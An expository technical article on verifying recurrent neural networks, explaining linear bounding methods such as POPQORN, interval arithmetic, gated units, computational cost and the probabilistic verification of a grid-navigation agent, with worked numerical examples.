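# Linearisation-based verification of recurrent neural networks, and why exact volume computation does not scale

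## Recurrent networks and what verification asks of them

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence, such as words or sensor readings, one element at a time and carries a short vector of numbers forward from each step to the next. Its output therefore depends on the whole sequence so far. Engineers use these networks for speech and text, and to control agents that observe only part of their surroundings.

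Neural network verification tries to prove statements about a network mathematically. Testing checks a finite list of inputs, whereas a proof covers a whole set at once, for instance every recording that differs from a given one by less than some small amount. Researchers built most verification tools for feed-forward networks, where data passes once from input to output and nothing carries over to the next input. *POPQORN* (Ko, Lyu and colleagues, 2019) gave the first method with guarantees for recurrent networks. It encloses the network's output between two linear functions of its input, a technique known as linearisation. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari and Marchesini, 2026) adapts that method to compute exactly what share of an agent's possible memories leads to a bad action. This takes far more computation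 than bounding an output, and it ran out of time on the paper's largest navigation problem, where the memory holds just 12 numbers.

### The hidden state

The simplest recurrent network, the "vanilla" or Elman network, has one update rule, which it applies at every time step t:

hₜ = σ(Wₓxₜ + Wₕhₜ₋₁ + bₕ)

Here xₜ is the input at step t and hₜ is the hidden state, a vector that acts as the network's memory. The matrices Wₓ and Wₕ and the vector bₕ contain the weights, which are fixed after training. The activation function σ acts on each entry separately. Common choices are ReLU, which turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves others unchanged, and tanh, which maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. A final linear step, yₜ = Vhₜ + c, turns the hidden state into an output. The number of entries in hₜ is the hidden width, d, so Wₕ is a d × d matrix.

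The weights are the same at every step. Substituting the rule into itself gives, after two steps,

h₂ = σ(Wₓx₂ + Wₕ σ(Wₓx₁ + Wₕh₀ + bₕ) + bₕ)

which is a feed-forward network with two layers, shared weights and a fresh input at each layer. A run of T steps unrolls into T layers in the same way, and this is how most verifiers treat a recurrent network.

Unrolling needs a fixed T, and without a limit on sequence length, verification can be undecidable. In the lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks*, Bollig (2026) proves that no algorithm can decide, for every network with a ReLU hidden state and a sigmoid output (which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1), whether some input sequence of any length produces an output of at least one half. The proof shows that such networks can simulate probabilistic finite automata, for which the same question was already known to be undecidable.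 For some narrower families of networks, however, guarantees are possible without a fixed length. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, derive them for certain unlimited contexts in models such as Mamba and minGRU, two recent recurrent designs that multiply each entry of the state by a non-negative factor that depends only on the input.

Older, widely used designs are harder to verify. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) adds a second vector, the cell state, and three gates. A gate is a vector of numbers between 0 and 1, computed from the current input and the previous hidden state, that multiplies another vector entry by entry. The forget gate scales down the old cell state, the input gate scales the new content added to it, and the output gate sets how much of the result passes into the hidden state. The gated recurrent unit (GRU) has no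 cell state and only two gates. Its update gate blends the old hidden state with a new candidate, and its reset gate controls how much of the old state is used to compute that candidate. Because the candidate is the output of a tanh, every entry of a GRU's hidden state stays between −1 and 1 if it starts there.

Gates help a network retain information over many steps, but they also make proofs harder. In a vanilla network, a verifier only has to bound a function of one variable at each unit. With gates, it must also bound products of quantities that vary together, which Ko and colleagues call cross-nonlinearity.

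### An agent on a grid

The agent that Marzari and Marchesini verify starts in the top-left corner of a square grid and has to reach a goal in the bottom-right corner. Randomly placed obstacles fill about 20% of the cells but always leave at least one clear path. The agent can move one cell in any of the four compass directions, and it observes only the cells next to it. The task has three versions: a 4×4 grid with a GRU of width 4, an 8×8 grid with width 8, and a 16×16 grid with width 12.

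Tasks like this are partially observable, meaning that the current observation does not determine where the agent is. Two cells at opposite ends of the grid can have identical neighbours but require different moves. The agent can distinguish them using a record of its route so far, which the hidden state has to supply.

The training method is deep recurrent Q-learning, which Hausknecht and Stone (2015), in *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs*, introduced for Atari video games. A Q-value Q(s, a) estimates the total future reward from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards, with each further step of delay shrinking a reward by a factor γ. Learning moves the estimate towards the reward r that the agent actually received plus the discounted value of the best action a′ in the next state s′:

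Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

where α is the size of the step. A deep Q-network replaces the table of Q-values with a neural network. Hausknecht and Stone swapped one layer of that network for an LSTM, so that the estimates could depend on past frames. In the game of Pong a single frame gives the position of the ball but not its direction. Their network played well all the same with one frame at a time, even when a coin flip blanked out each frame with probability one half. On nine standard games, where four frames of input already settle the state, the recurrent version did about as well as the ordinary one on average. Memory was useful for making up missing information and gave no general advantage beyond that.

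For the grid task, Marzari and Marchesini replaced the LSTM with a GRU, set γ to 0.9, and trained ten policies independently for each grid size. A trained policy takes the action with the highest Q-value. The forbidden action is any move that collides with an obstacle. An obstacle in the next cell is always in view, so an agent without memory could learn to avoid it. If a policy given the same observation steps into the obstacle from some hidden states and avoids it from others, the difference comes from its memory alone.

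### Three questions

All the verification questions here use an extra network output, the margin, which is positive exactly when the behaviour is acceptable. For a classifier, the margin can be the score of the correct label minus the highest score of any other label. For the grid agent, it can be the highest Q-value among the permitted actions minus the Q-value of the forbidden one.

The most common verification question is whether the margin is positive for every input in a given set, usually all sequences in which each input lies within a perturbation radius ρ of its original value. VNN-COMP, the annual competition for verification tools, scores answers to such questions. According to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, a tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, lost 150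 for a wrong answer, and received none for a timeout or an "unknown". Recurrent networks play little part in the competition. The organisers' overview sorts 25 of the 30 benchmarks by network type, and none of the 25 is recurrent, although the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, can handle such networks.

One can also ask how large ρ can be before some perturbation changes the label. The exact answer is the size of the smallest such perturbation. Ko and colleagues compute a certified lower bound on this size, and no perturbation below that bound changes the label. Any successful attack gives an upper bound, since it finds a perturbation of known size that changes the label. The set of allowed inputs grows with ρ, so one can also find a certified radius by running a yes/no verifier at different values of ρ and bisecting. The method of Ko and colleagues also allows perturbations at a single step, such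 as one word of a sentence, with the rest of the sequence held fixed.

The third kind of answer is a volume, the share of possible hidden states that give a margin of zero or less when the current observation is fixed. A yes/no verifier gives the same result for a policy that fails from one hidden state in a million and a policy that fails from half of them. Marzari and Marchesini want a volume because it distinguishes the two. It is unclear, though, which hidden states should count as possible, since a trained agent reaches only some of the vectors that one could write down.

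### A network small enough to do by hand

Marzari and Marchesini give a toy case with a single ReLU unit, all weights equal to 1, no biases, and a hidden state that starts at 0. The inputs are 1 and then 2, and the perturbation radius is 1, so x₁ lies in [0, 2] and x₂ in [1, 3]. Interval arithmetic replaces each number with a range and works out the range of every result:

h₁ = ReLU(0 + [0, 2]) = [0, 2]

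h₂ = ReLU([0, 2] + [1, 3]) = [1, 5]

The output equals h₂, so it lies between 1 and 5. If the property is that the output stays positive, the answer is yes.

The same unit can illustrate the other two questions. For the radius question, we treat ρ as a variable. Up to ρ = 1, the lowest possible output is (1 − ρ) + (2 − ρ) = 3 − 2ρ. Beyond that, the ReLU keeps the lower bound of h₁ at 0, and the lowest output is 2 − ρ, which reaches 0 at ρ = 2. Every radius below 2 is therefore safe, but a radius of 2 is not, because the inputs −1 and 0 then give an output of 0.

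To compute the volume, suppose the second input is fixed at 2 and any output of 3 or less is forbidden. A hidden state h₁ in [0, 2] then gives the output h₁ + 2, which is forbidden when h₁ is at most 1, so half of the interval violates the rule. This is easy to calculate because the violating set is a line segment. For the agent on the 16×16 grid, the violating set is a region of 12-dimensional space, and nobody can determine its shape by inspecting the weights.

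### Sound, complete, and neither

The intervals in the toy case are exact because the weights are positive, so the output can take every value from 1 to 5. Xie and Alanwar prove the corresponding fact for linear updates, where the ranges lose no precision from one step to the next as long as the recurrent weights are non-negative.

Interval arithmetic cannot prove a slightly different property, that the hidden state always grows, meaning h₂ − h₁ is positive. The property holds in the toy case because h₂ = h₁ + x₂, so the difference is x₂, which is at least 1. But interval arithmetic subtracts the range of h₁, [0, 2], from the range of h₂, [1, 5], and gets [−1, 5], which includes negative values. A difference of −1 would require h₂ = 1 and h₁ = 2, and no input produces that pair. Linear bounds do better here because they express both hidden states in terms of the inputs, so h₁ cancels.

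The range [−1, 5] is an over-approximation, meaning that it contains every value the network can produce and possibly others. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines a verifier as sound if the property holds whenever the verifier returns "true", and complete if it returns "true" whenever the property holds. A method that relies on over-approximation can be sound, since a property that holds on the larger set also holds on the smaller one. It is generally not complete, because a value in the larger set that violates the property may be one the network cannot produce, and the verifier should then return "unknown".

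Lin and Hong (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, describe how over-approximation error from one step re-enters through the recurrent connections and accumulates, until the verifier fails to certify inputs that are robust. Xie and Alanwar construct an extreme case, an LSTM with two hidden units whose true range of hidden states shrinks in proportion to the perturbation, but whose interval range settles at a width of at least 0.94 after enough steps, no matter how small the perturbation is.

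Even a sound verifier proves properties of an idealised network that computes with real numbers, whereas computers round. In single precision 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ comes out as 0, and in double precision as 1. Szász and colleagues exploited such differences to build networks that behave correctly in exact arithmetic but fail on particular hardware or software, and every verifier they tested missed the problem. Because they sabotaged these networks on purpose, the result is little evidence of how often rounding matters by accident. Still, a proof about the grid agent, or any other network, applies to its equations and not necessarily to the program that runs them.

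The three questions also differ greatly in how much computation they need. Interval and linear bounds are quick to compute because the method can return "unknown" when they are too loose. Deciding an exact yes or no is already coNP-complete for feed-forward ReLU networks, as Bollig shows, so every known algorithm can take exponential time in the worst case. Finding a radius takes a handful of yes/no answers. Computing an exact volume is, as far as anyone knows, harder still.

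## Linear bounds carried back through time

POPQORN, the method of Ko and colleagues, encloses an output between two linear functions that are valid for every input sequence within the perturbation radius ρ. A simple formula gives the largest and smallest values of a linear function on such a set, and these values bound the output. Constructing the two functions is harder, because the network applies a nonlinear function at every step.

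Two of POPQORN's six authors, Tsui-Wei Weng and Luca Daniel, had already worked on the same problem for feed-forward networks. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, bounded the outputs of ReLU networks. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, extended the approach to tanh, sigmoid and other activation functions. POPQORN extends it to handle gates and inputs that arrive one step at a time.

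### Lines that hold on a whole interval

In much of engineering, linearising a function means replacing it with its tangent at some operating point. The tangent is accurate near that point, but further away the error can have either sign. For example, the tangent to tanh at 0 is the line z, which lies above the curve for positive z and below it for negative z, so a verifier that used it as an upper bound would be wrong for every negative input.

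POPQORN encloses each unit between two lines instead. Let z be a unit's pre-activation, meaning the number that goes into its activation function σ, and suppose z can take any value from l to u. The two lines have to satisfy

αᴸz + βᴸ ≤ σ(z) ≤ αᵁz + βᵁ for every z from l to u

so they depend on the interval as well as on the function. A tangent can serve as one of them where the curve bends the right way. Tanh is concave for positive inputs, and there Zhang and colleagues use a tangent as the upper line and the chord between the two ends of the interval as the lower line. For negative inputs, where tanh is convex, they swap the two. If the interval contains 0, their upper line runs from the left end of the curve to a point on the right-hand side where it just touches, and a short numerical search finds that point. On the interval from −1 to 1 the line touches near z = 0.46 and is roughly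 0.816z + 0.055. By symmetry, the lower line is 0.816z − 0.055. The true curve lies somewhere in the gap of 0.11 between them.

ReLU is simpler. If l is at least 0, the output equals the input, and if u is at most 0, the output is 0, so in both cases a single line is exact. Only an unstable neuron, with l below 0 and u above it, needs two different lines. Weng and colleagues draw the upper line through both ends of the graph and the lower line parallel to it through the origin:

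u/(u − l) · z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u/(u − l) · (z − l)

The vertical gap between these lines is −lu/(u − l), which is 0.5 on the interval [−1, 1] and grows as the interval widens. The lower line does not have to be parallel to the upper one, since any slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound. Zhang and colleagues choose a slope of 1 when u is at least as large as −l and a slope of 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the line and the function.

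### From the output back to the inputs

Our example is a vanilla network that runs for two steps. Its pre-activations are zₜ = Wₓxₜ + Wₕhₜ₋₁ + bₕ, its hidden states are hₜ = σ(zₜ), and its single output is y = Vh₂ + c, where V is a row of d weights. We assume for now that we know an interval for every entry of z₁ and z₂, and therefore have two lines for every unit.

The output is a weighted sum of the units at step 2. For an upper bound on the sum, we replace a unit with its upper line if its weight is positive and with its lower line if its weight is negative, because under a negative weight the smallest value of the unit makes the largest contribution. Let α₂,ᵢ and β₂,ᵢ be the slope and intercept that this rule picks for unit i. Let A₂ be the row with entries Vᵢα₂,ᵢ, and let k₂ be the sum of all the Vᵢβ₂,ᵢ. Then

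y ≤ A₂z₂ + k₂ + c

Since z₂ is a linear function of x₂ and h₁, writing out its definition introduces no further error:

y ≤ A₂Wₓx₂ + (A₂Wₕ)h₁ + A₂bₕ + k₂ + c

Now the bound is a weighted sum of the units at step 1, with the row A₂Wₕ in the place that V had before. We apply the same rule again, this time choosing lines by the signs in A₂Wₕ, and define A₁ and k₁ accordingly:

y ≤ A₁Wₓx₁ + A₂Wₓx₂ + A₁Wₕh₀ + (A₁ + A₂)bₕ + k₁ + k₂ + c

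Back-substitution leaves only the inputs, the initial hidden state and constants, and takes T rounds for a sequence of T steps. The lower bound on y comes from the same procedure with the choice of lines reversed. It generally needs its own rows A₁ and A₂, because different lines can have different slopes.

It remains to find the largest value of the right-hand side. Write each input as x̂ₜ + δₜ, where x̂ₜ is the original value and δₜ is a perturbation of size at most ρ. By Hölder's inequality, a row a multiplied by such a perturbation gives at most ρ‖a‖\*, where ‖a‖\* is the dual of the norm that measures δₜ, and some allowed perturbation reaches this value. The upper bound is therefore

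y ≤ A₁Wₓx̂₁ + A₂Wₓx̂₂ + ρ(‖A₁Wₓ‖\* + ‖A₂Wₓ‖\*) + A₁Wₕh₀ + (A₁ + A₂)bₕ + k₁ + k₂ + c

If each input entry can change independently by up to ρ, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, because the worst perturbation moves every entry by ρ in the direction that raises the bound. The Euclidean norm is its own dual. If ρ limits the sum of the absolute changes, the worst perturbation changes only the entry whose coefficient has the largest absolute value, and the dual norm is that absolute value.

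Ko and colleagues allow a perturbation of size up to ρ at each step separately, so a whole sequence of T steps can move by as much as √T · ρ in the Euclidean norm. When only one step may change, the norm terms of the other steps disappear. Each hidden state before that step then has only one possible value, so the linear bounds are exact there.

This formula treats the initial hidden state h₀ as a fixed vector. If h₀ could be anywhere in a box, one more norm term, computed from its row of coefficients A₁Wₕ, would account for it. The same calculation can therefore be used for the grid agent, where the question is what the policy does from many different hidden states.

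The lines depend on intervals, which POPQORN computes one time step at a time, starting with the first. The pre-activations z₁ are linear in x₁, so Hölder's inequality gives their exact ranges, and these determine the lines for step 1. The method then treats each entry of z₂ as an output, carries its bounds back to the inputs, and uses the result to determine the lines for step 2. After doing this for every step, it bounds the real output.

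### Three units, two steps

A small network shows what back-substitution gains over interval arithmetic. Its hidden state has three entries:

pₜ = ReLU(xₜ)

qₜ = ReLU(xₜ + 1)

rₜ = ReLU(qₜ₋₁ − pₜ₋₁ + xₜ)

The hidden state starts at 0, input x₁ lies in [−1, 1], input x₂ lies in [0, 0.5], and the output is r₂. Unlike the single-unit network of the previous section, this one has a negative recurrent weight, the −1 on pₜ₋₁.

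Interval arithmetic puts p₁ in [0, 1] and q₁ in [0, 2]. The pre-activation of r₂ is q₁ − p₁ + x₂, so its bounds are [0 − 1 + 0, 2 − 0 + 0.5] = [−1, 2.5], which makes r₂ an unstable neuron. But a value of −1 would require q₁ = 0 and p₁ = 1, and x₁ would have to be both −1 and 1.

Linear bounds keep track of x₁. The pre-activation of q₁ is x₁ + 1, which is never negative, so q₁ equals x₁ + 1 exactly. The pre-activation of p₁ is x₁, which ranges over [−1, 1], so the parallel lines for p₁ are x₁/2 and (x₁ + 1)/2. Since p₁ has a weight of −1, the upper bound uses its lower line:

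q₁ − p₁ + x₂ ≤ (x₁ + 1) − x₁/2 + x₂ = x₁/2 + x₂ + 1 ≤ 2

The lower bound uses its upper line:

q₁ − p₁ + x₂ ≥ (x₁ + 1) − (x₁ + 1)/2 + x₂ = (x₁ + 1)/2 + x₂ ≥ 0

The pre-activation of r₂ therefore lies in [0, 2]. This makes r₂ stable, so its ReLU adds no error and the output also lies in [0, 2].

The general formula gives the same answer. The output weights are V = (0, 0, 1), and A₂ equals V because r₂ is stable. Multiplying by Wₕ gives (−1, 1, 0), the weights on p₁, q₁ and r₁. Applying the slopes at step 1 gives A₁ = (−1/2, 1, 0). The resulting coefficients are 1/2 on x₁ and 1 on x₂. The original inputs are 0 and 0.25, with perturbation radii of 1 and 0.25 respectively. The upper bound is 2, the sum of 0.25 from the original inputs, 1/2 + 0.25 from the perturbations, and 1 from the bias of q.

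The output never exceeds 1.5. When x₁ is positive, q₁ − p₁ is 1, and when x₁ is negative, it is x₁ + 1, which is less than 1. The upper bound is 0.5 too high only because the lower line for p₁ is 0.5 at x₁ = 1, where p₁ is 1.

Using interval arithmetic at the hidden steps and back-substitution only for the output would take less computation but be less accurate. In this example, r₂ would have the range [−1, 2.5] and an upper line of slope 2.5/3.5 = 5/7. The bound on the output would then be 5/7 · (2 + 1) ≈ 2.14.

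In this example, the rule of Zhang and colleagues gives a tighter upper bound than the parallel lines. It sets the slope of the lower line for p₁ to 1, so x₁ cancels completely and the upper bound becomes 1 + x₂, which is at most 1.5, the exact maximum. But if the output were p₁ itself, a lower line of slope 1 would give a lower bound of −1, whereas a slope of 0 would give the correct value of 0. The best line therefore depends on the property being proved. *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ryou, Chen and colleagues, 2020) makes this point, drawing on earlier work on ReLU networks, and presents a verifier that adjusts its bounds to the property.

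### The largest radius that passes

For a classifier, Ko and colleagues count a radius as certified if the lower bound on the correct label's score is at least as high as the upper bound on every other score. Bounding the margin between two scores directly is usually better. The margin is a weighted sum of the last hidden state, with weights equal to the difference between two rows of V, so one can carry it back to the inputs as a single quantity. Anything the two scores have in common then cancels instead of being bounded separately for each score. Weng and colleagues recommend this for feed-forward networks, and the algebra is the same for recurrent ones.

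POPQORN uses binary search to find the largest radius that passes, because no formula gives it. The norm terms grow in proportion to ρ, but a larger ρ also widens the interval of every hidden unit, which changes the lines and therefore all the coefficients. The search repeats the whole calculation for each trial value of ρ.

In the three-unit network, suppose the original inputs are 0 and 0.25, each may move by up to ρ, and the output must stay below 1.75. With parallel lines, the upper bound is 1.25 + 1.5ρ for the relevant values of ρ. A search starting at ρ = 0.5 gets a bound of 2, which fails. At 0.25 the bound is 1.625, which passes. At 0.375 it is about 1.81, which fails, and at 0.3125 it is about 1.72, which passes. The search converges to 1/3, but the true limit is 1/2, as the following comparison shows.

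| Method | Range of r₂ in the original example | Upper bound on r₂ at radius ρ | Radii certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | [0, 2.5] | 1.25 + 2ρ | below 1/4 |
| Parallel lines | [0, 2] | 1.25 + 1.5ρ | below 1/3 |
| Lower line of slope 1 for p₁ | [0, 1.5] | 1.25 + ρ | below 1/2 |
| True values | [0, 1.5] | 1.25 + ρ | below 1/2 |

There is generally no guarantee of how close the certified radius is to the true one, and fast methods probably cannot provide one. Weng and colleagues prove a hardness result for feed-forward ReLU networks when ρ limits the sum of the absolute changes. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a lower bound within a factor of 0.99 ln n of the true radius on every network with n neurons. Any fast method is therefore likely to be very loose on some networks, though not necessarily on the networks people actually train.

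### Gates and bounding planes

Each of the three gates in an LSTM is a sigmoid that multiplies another quantity. The forget gate's product is sigmoid(v)·w, where w is an entry of the old cell state. The input and output gates' products have the form sigmoid(v)·tanh(w), because the new content and the cell state both pass through a tanh first.

Lines are not enough for these products. If we bounded each factor by a line and multiplied the two lines, the result would contain a term in v·w, and back-substitution works only with linear expressions. The graph of a product of this kind is a surface over the plane of v and w, so Ko and colleagues enclose it between two planes:

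aᴸv + bᴸw + gᴸ ≤ sigmoid(v)·tanh(w) ≤ aᵁv + bᵁw + gᵁ

The inequalities must hold for every v and w in the rectangle defined by their two intervals. Flat planes at the product's largest and smallest values on the rectangle always work, but tilted planes can be much tighter. For sigmoid(v)·w with v in [−2, 2] and w in [−1, 1], the flat planes lie at about 0.881 and −0.881, a gap of 1.762. The planes 0.5w + 0.381 and 0.5w − 0.381 also enclose the surface, with a gap of only 0.762.

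Good planes are harder to find than good lines because, as Ryou and colleagues explain, these surfaces are neither convex nor concave, so the best planes have no closed form. They describe finding a plane below sigmoid(v)·tanh(w) as a problem in six variables: three coefficients for the plane, two coordinates for a point in the rectangle, and a Lagrange multiplier that enforces the constraint. Ko and colleagues choose each plane by solving a constrained optimisation problem with gradient descent.

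Ryou and colleagues object that this search is slow and is not guaranteed to converge or find the best plane. A suboptimal plane still gives valid but looser bounds, whereas a plane that cuts through the surface, even slightly, would invalidate the proof. Their own later method guards against this by fitting a plane to sampled points and then shifting it by the largest violation anywhere in the rectangle.

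Once the planes are in place, back-substitution works much as before. Each entry of the last hidden state is a product sigmoid(v)·tanh(w), where v is the pre-activation of the output gate and w is an entry of the cell state. The sign of the output weight determines whether to use the upper or the lower plane. This substitution leaves one coefficient on v and another on w. The pre-activation v is already linear in the current input and the previous hidden state. The cell entry w is the sum of the two remaining products, and the sign of its coefficient determines which planes to use for both. The resulting bound is linear in the current input, the previous hidden state and the previous cell state. An LSTM therefore needs two rows of coefficients at each step back, one for the hidden state and one for the cell state, whereas a vanilla network needs only one.

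The GRU, the type of network that controls the grid agent, requires no new kind of plane. In one common form its update is

hₜ = (1 − sigmoid(v))·tanh(w) + sigmoid(v)·hₜ₋₁

where v is the pre-activation of the update gate, w is that of the candidate, and the multiplication is entry by entry. Since 1 − sigmoid(v) equals sigmoid(−v), both products have forms that already occur in the LSTM. The reset gate adds a third product, again of the form sigmoid(v)·w, inside the tanh of the candidate. The method has to bound this inner product before it knows the range of the candidate, and back-substitution has to pass through a second layer of planes within the same time step. A GRU has no cell state, so only one row of coefficients goes back to the previous step. The final formula that Ko and colleagues give has the same shape as the one for vanilla networks, with a term for the original inputs, ρ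 times a dual norm for each step, a term for the initial hidden state, and constants.

The planes discard some information. The rectangle treats v and w as independent, although both depend on the same input and previous hidden state, so parts of the rectangle may be impossible to reach. *Cert-RNN* (Du, Ji and colleagues) describes POPQORN more broadly as a form of interval arithmetic that does not preserve correlations between variables. This description fits the rectangles but not the back-substitution. In the three-unit network, x₁ affects the output through both p₁ and q₁, and back-substitution combines the two effects into a single coefficient of 1/2 before the worst case is computed.

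### How the work grows

To count the operations for a vanilla network, start with a single pre-activation at step t. Carrying its bound back to the first step takes t − 1 rounds, and each round multiplies a row of d numbers by the d × d matrix Wₕ, which takes d² multiplications. Step t has d pre-activations, so its intervals cost (t − 1)d³ multiplications. Summing over all T steps gives

d³ · (0 + 1 + 2 + … + (T − 1)) = d³ · T(T − 1)/2

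so the work grows roughly as T²d³. The products with Wₓ add a similar amount if each input has about as many entries as the hidden state. Zhang and colleagues obtain the same rate for a feed-forward network, with the number of layers in place of T. The final output adds little, since bounding it takes one backward pass with a single row, or about Td² multiplications. Almost all the effort goes into the intervals at the hidden steps.

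For a hidden width of 12 and a sequence of 20 steps, the formula gives about 330,000 multiplications, which an ordinary computer completes in a fraction of a second. Doubling the sequence length multiplies the work by about four, and doubling the width multiplies it by eight. With parallel lines, the upper and lower bounds have the same slopes and can share one set of rows; otherwise they need separate rows, which roughly doubles the total. A binary search multiplies the work by the number of radii it tries, but 20 trials are enough to narrow the initial range by a factor of a million.

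Gates add computation to each step. An LSTM has four pre-activations per unit, compared with one in a vanilla network, and each of the unit's three products needs an upper and a lower plane. This requires 6dT planes for each radius, or 1,440 for the same width and length. The number of planes grows only linearly with the width, but each plane requires its own run of gradient descent, whereas the lines for a ReLU unit take a single division. If each run has a fixed number of iterations, the total computation still grows polynomially.

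The running time stays polynomial because the method never has to determine whether an unstable neuron is on or off. A network with N such neurons can have up to 2ᴺ combinations of on and off, and two lines per neuron cover all of them at once. The number of unstable neurons affects how tight the bounds are but hardly affects how long they take to compute.

For a given sequence and radius, POPQORN returns a linear lower bound and a linear upper bound on each output, together with the minimum of the first and the maximum of the second. The binary search adds a certified radius, but none of these results is a volume. In the three-unit network with the original input ranges, the output bounds are 0 and 2, so they cannot settle whether the output stays below 1.75 or whether it stays below 1.25. No pair of inputs produces an output of 1.75 or more, but 9/32 of all pairs, or about 28%, produce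 an output of 1.25 or more.

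## Tightness and cost as networks grow

In the three-unit example, parallel lines put the upper bound a third above the true maximum. The error can be far larger on trained networks. Widening the hidden state mostly adds computation time, while lengthening the sequence adds computation time and also loosens the bounds. This loosening is the main limit on certificates for recurrent networks.

### Certified radii on handwritten digits

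Ko and colleagues trained 12 vanilla networks and LSTMs on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each image has 784 pixels, which the networks read as a sequence of 4, 7 or 14 slices. For each test image, they computed POPQORN's certified radius and the radius at which an attack changed the label. The averages below are for some of the vanilla networks, when every pixel may change by up to ρ.

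| Time steps | Hidden width | Certified radius | Radius found by attack | Attack ÷ certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | 0.0190 | 0.256 | 13.5 |
| 4 | 64 | 0.0219 | 0.296 | 13.5 |
| 4 | 128 | 0.0243 | 0.354 | 14.6 |
| 7 | 64 | 0.0131 | 0.266 | 20 |
| 14 | 64 | 0.0087 | 0.327 | 38 |

The true radius lies between the certified radius and the one found by the attack, and a better attack might have found smaller changes. The last column therefore gives only an upper limit on how loose the bounds are on average. Wider networks have larger certified radii, but the attack also needs larger changes to fool them, so the ratio barely changes. This suggests that wider networks are probably more robust and that their bounds are about as loose as those for narrower networks.

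Length has a different effect. From 4 to 14 steps, the certified radius falls by 60%, while the attack's radius rises slightly overall. Ko and colleagues' uncertified estimate of the true radius, based on sampled gradients, shows no overall decline either (0.110, 0.101 and 0.126 at 4, 7 and 14 steps). So the fall in the certified radius comes mostly from looser bounds. The comparison is fair in this norm because cutting an image into more slices does not change which images are allowed. It would be misleading in the Euclidean norm because the radius applies to each slice separately. The certified Euclidean radius per slice drops from 0.249 to 0.053 between 4 and 14 steps, a factor of 4.7, but the radius for the whole image drops only from about 0.50 to 0.20.

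LSTMs behaved similarly. At 4 steps, the certified radius was 0.0202 with 32 units and 0.0218 with both 64 and 128 units. With 32 units, the radius fell to 0.0165 at 7 steps and 0.0099 at 14.

Computing these certificates for 1,000 images on a server with 16 GPUs took about four hours for LSTMs with 4 steps and a day for those with 14. That is roughly 4 and 23 GPU-minutes per image. These figures date from 2019, and later methods are faster and tighter.

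### How the error builds up

Overestimates accumulate because a wider interval pushes a unit's two lines further apart, which widens the intervals at the next step. This can happen even when the early input has less and less effect on the network's actual state.

Xie and Alanwar measured the effect on LSTMs and GRUs with two layers of 64 units, trained to classify film reviews. They perturbed a single word and measured how the largest perturbation the verifier could certify depended on the word's distance from the end of the review. With interval arithmetic, the median certified radius 16 words from the end was at most about a ten-thousandth of the radius one word from the end, the last position they tested. At 128 words, there were no certificates. For the typical review, the true effect of a small perturbation shrank as the network read on, while the computed intervals widened by a factor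 of between 1.17 and 2.3 per word. Even at the lowest rate, 64 words would multiply the width by about 28,000 if nothing capped it.

Linear bounds do much better. Xie and Alanwar ran CROWN, the feed-forward method of Zhang and colleagues, on the unrolled networks. At 64 words from the end, it kept at least a tenth of the nearest word's radius on every review they tried, 20 for each trained network. A faster hybrid uses interval arithmetic for the hidden steps and back-substitution only for the output. This shortcut barely loosened the bound in the three-unit example, but over dozens of steps it certified none of the reviews. Full back-substitution is slow, though, taking 160 to 181 seconds per bound on four processor threads.

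The same choice arises when a neural network controls a physical system. *Closing the Loop* (2026) distinguishes "concrete" analysis, which puts a new box around the system's state at every time step, from "symbolic" analysis, which bounds the state by linear functions of the initial state and all later disturbances. Boxing the state discards the correlations between its entries and between time steps.

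It is harder to tell how much of a small certified radius comes from approximation error and how much from the network. Ryou and colleagues took an LSTM that reads an image in 7 slices and perturbed one slice at a time. The certified radius was smallest for the first slices and grew towards the end. They attributed this to approximation error passing through more steps when the perturbed slice comes earlier. Ko and colleagues saw a similar trend in digits recorded as pen strokes, but attributed it to how the data is stored. Each point is recorded as a displacement from the one before, so moving an early point shifts every later one. Image slices are not linked in this way, so approximation error is the more likely explanation for the LSTM result, although the network could also depend more on the top of the image.

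### Better planes for the gates

After POPQORN, researchers mostly worked on the planes that enclose the products in an LSTM. Cert-RNN (2021) replaced POPQORN's numerical search with a case-by-case analysis of the products and used tangents to draw lines that fit sigmoid and tanh more closely. *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that Cert-RNN was more precise than POPQORN.

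PROVER, a verifier by Ryou and colleagues, finds each plane by solving a linear program that minimises the plane's total distance to the surface at 100 sampled points. The calculation is quick because the program has only three unknowns and an exact formula gives the shift that makes the plane valid between the points. On the LSTM with 7 slices, PROVER took an average of 65 seconds per image to certify a perturbation of the first slice, compared with 2,160 for POPQORN, and certified larger radii.

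The closest plane is not always the best one for the proof, so PROVER has an optional second stage. It divides the rectangle into triangles along each diagonal and fits another plane to samples from each of the four triangles, while still requiring each plane to be valid on the whole rectangle. With the original plane, there are five candidates. Any weighted average of valid planes is also valid, so gradient descent can adjust the averaging weights for every product in the network to raise the lower bound on the margin. In Ryou and colleagues' example of a single LSTM step, the closest planes give a lower bound of −0.11, so the proof fails. Adjusting the weights raises the bound to 0.01, and the proof succeeds.

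The second stage is especially useful when LSTM layers are stacked, so that each layer's hidden states are the next layer's inputs. On a two-layer network with 32 units per layer and 4 slices, it raised the share of certified images from 39% to 89% at a radius of 0.013.

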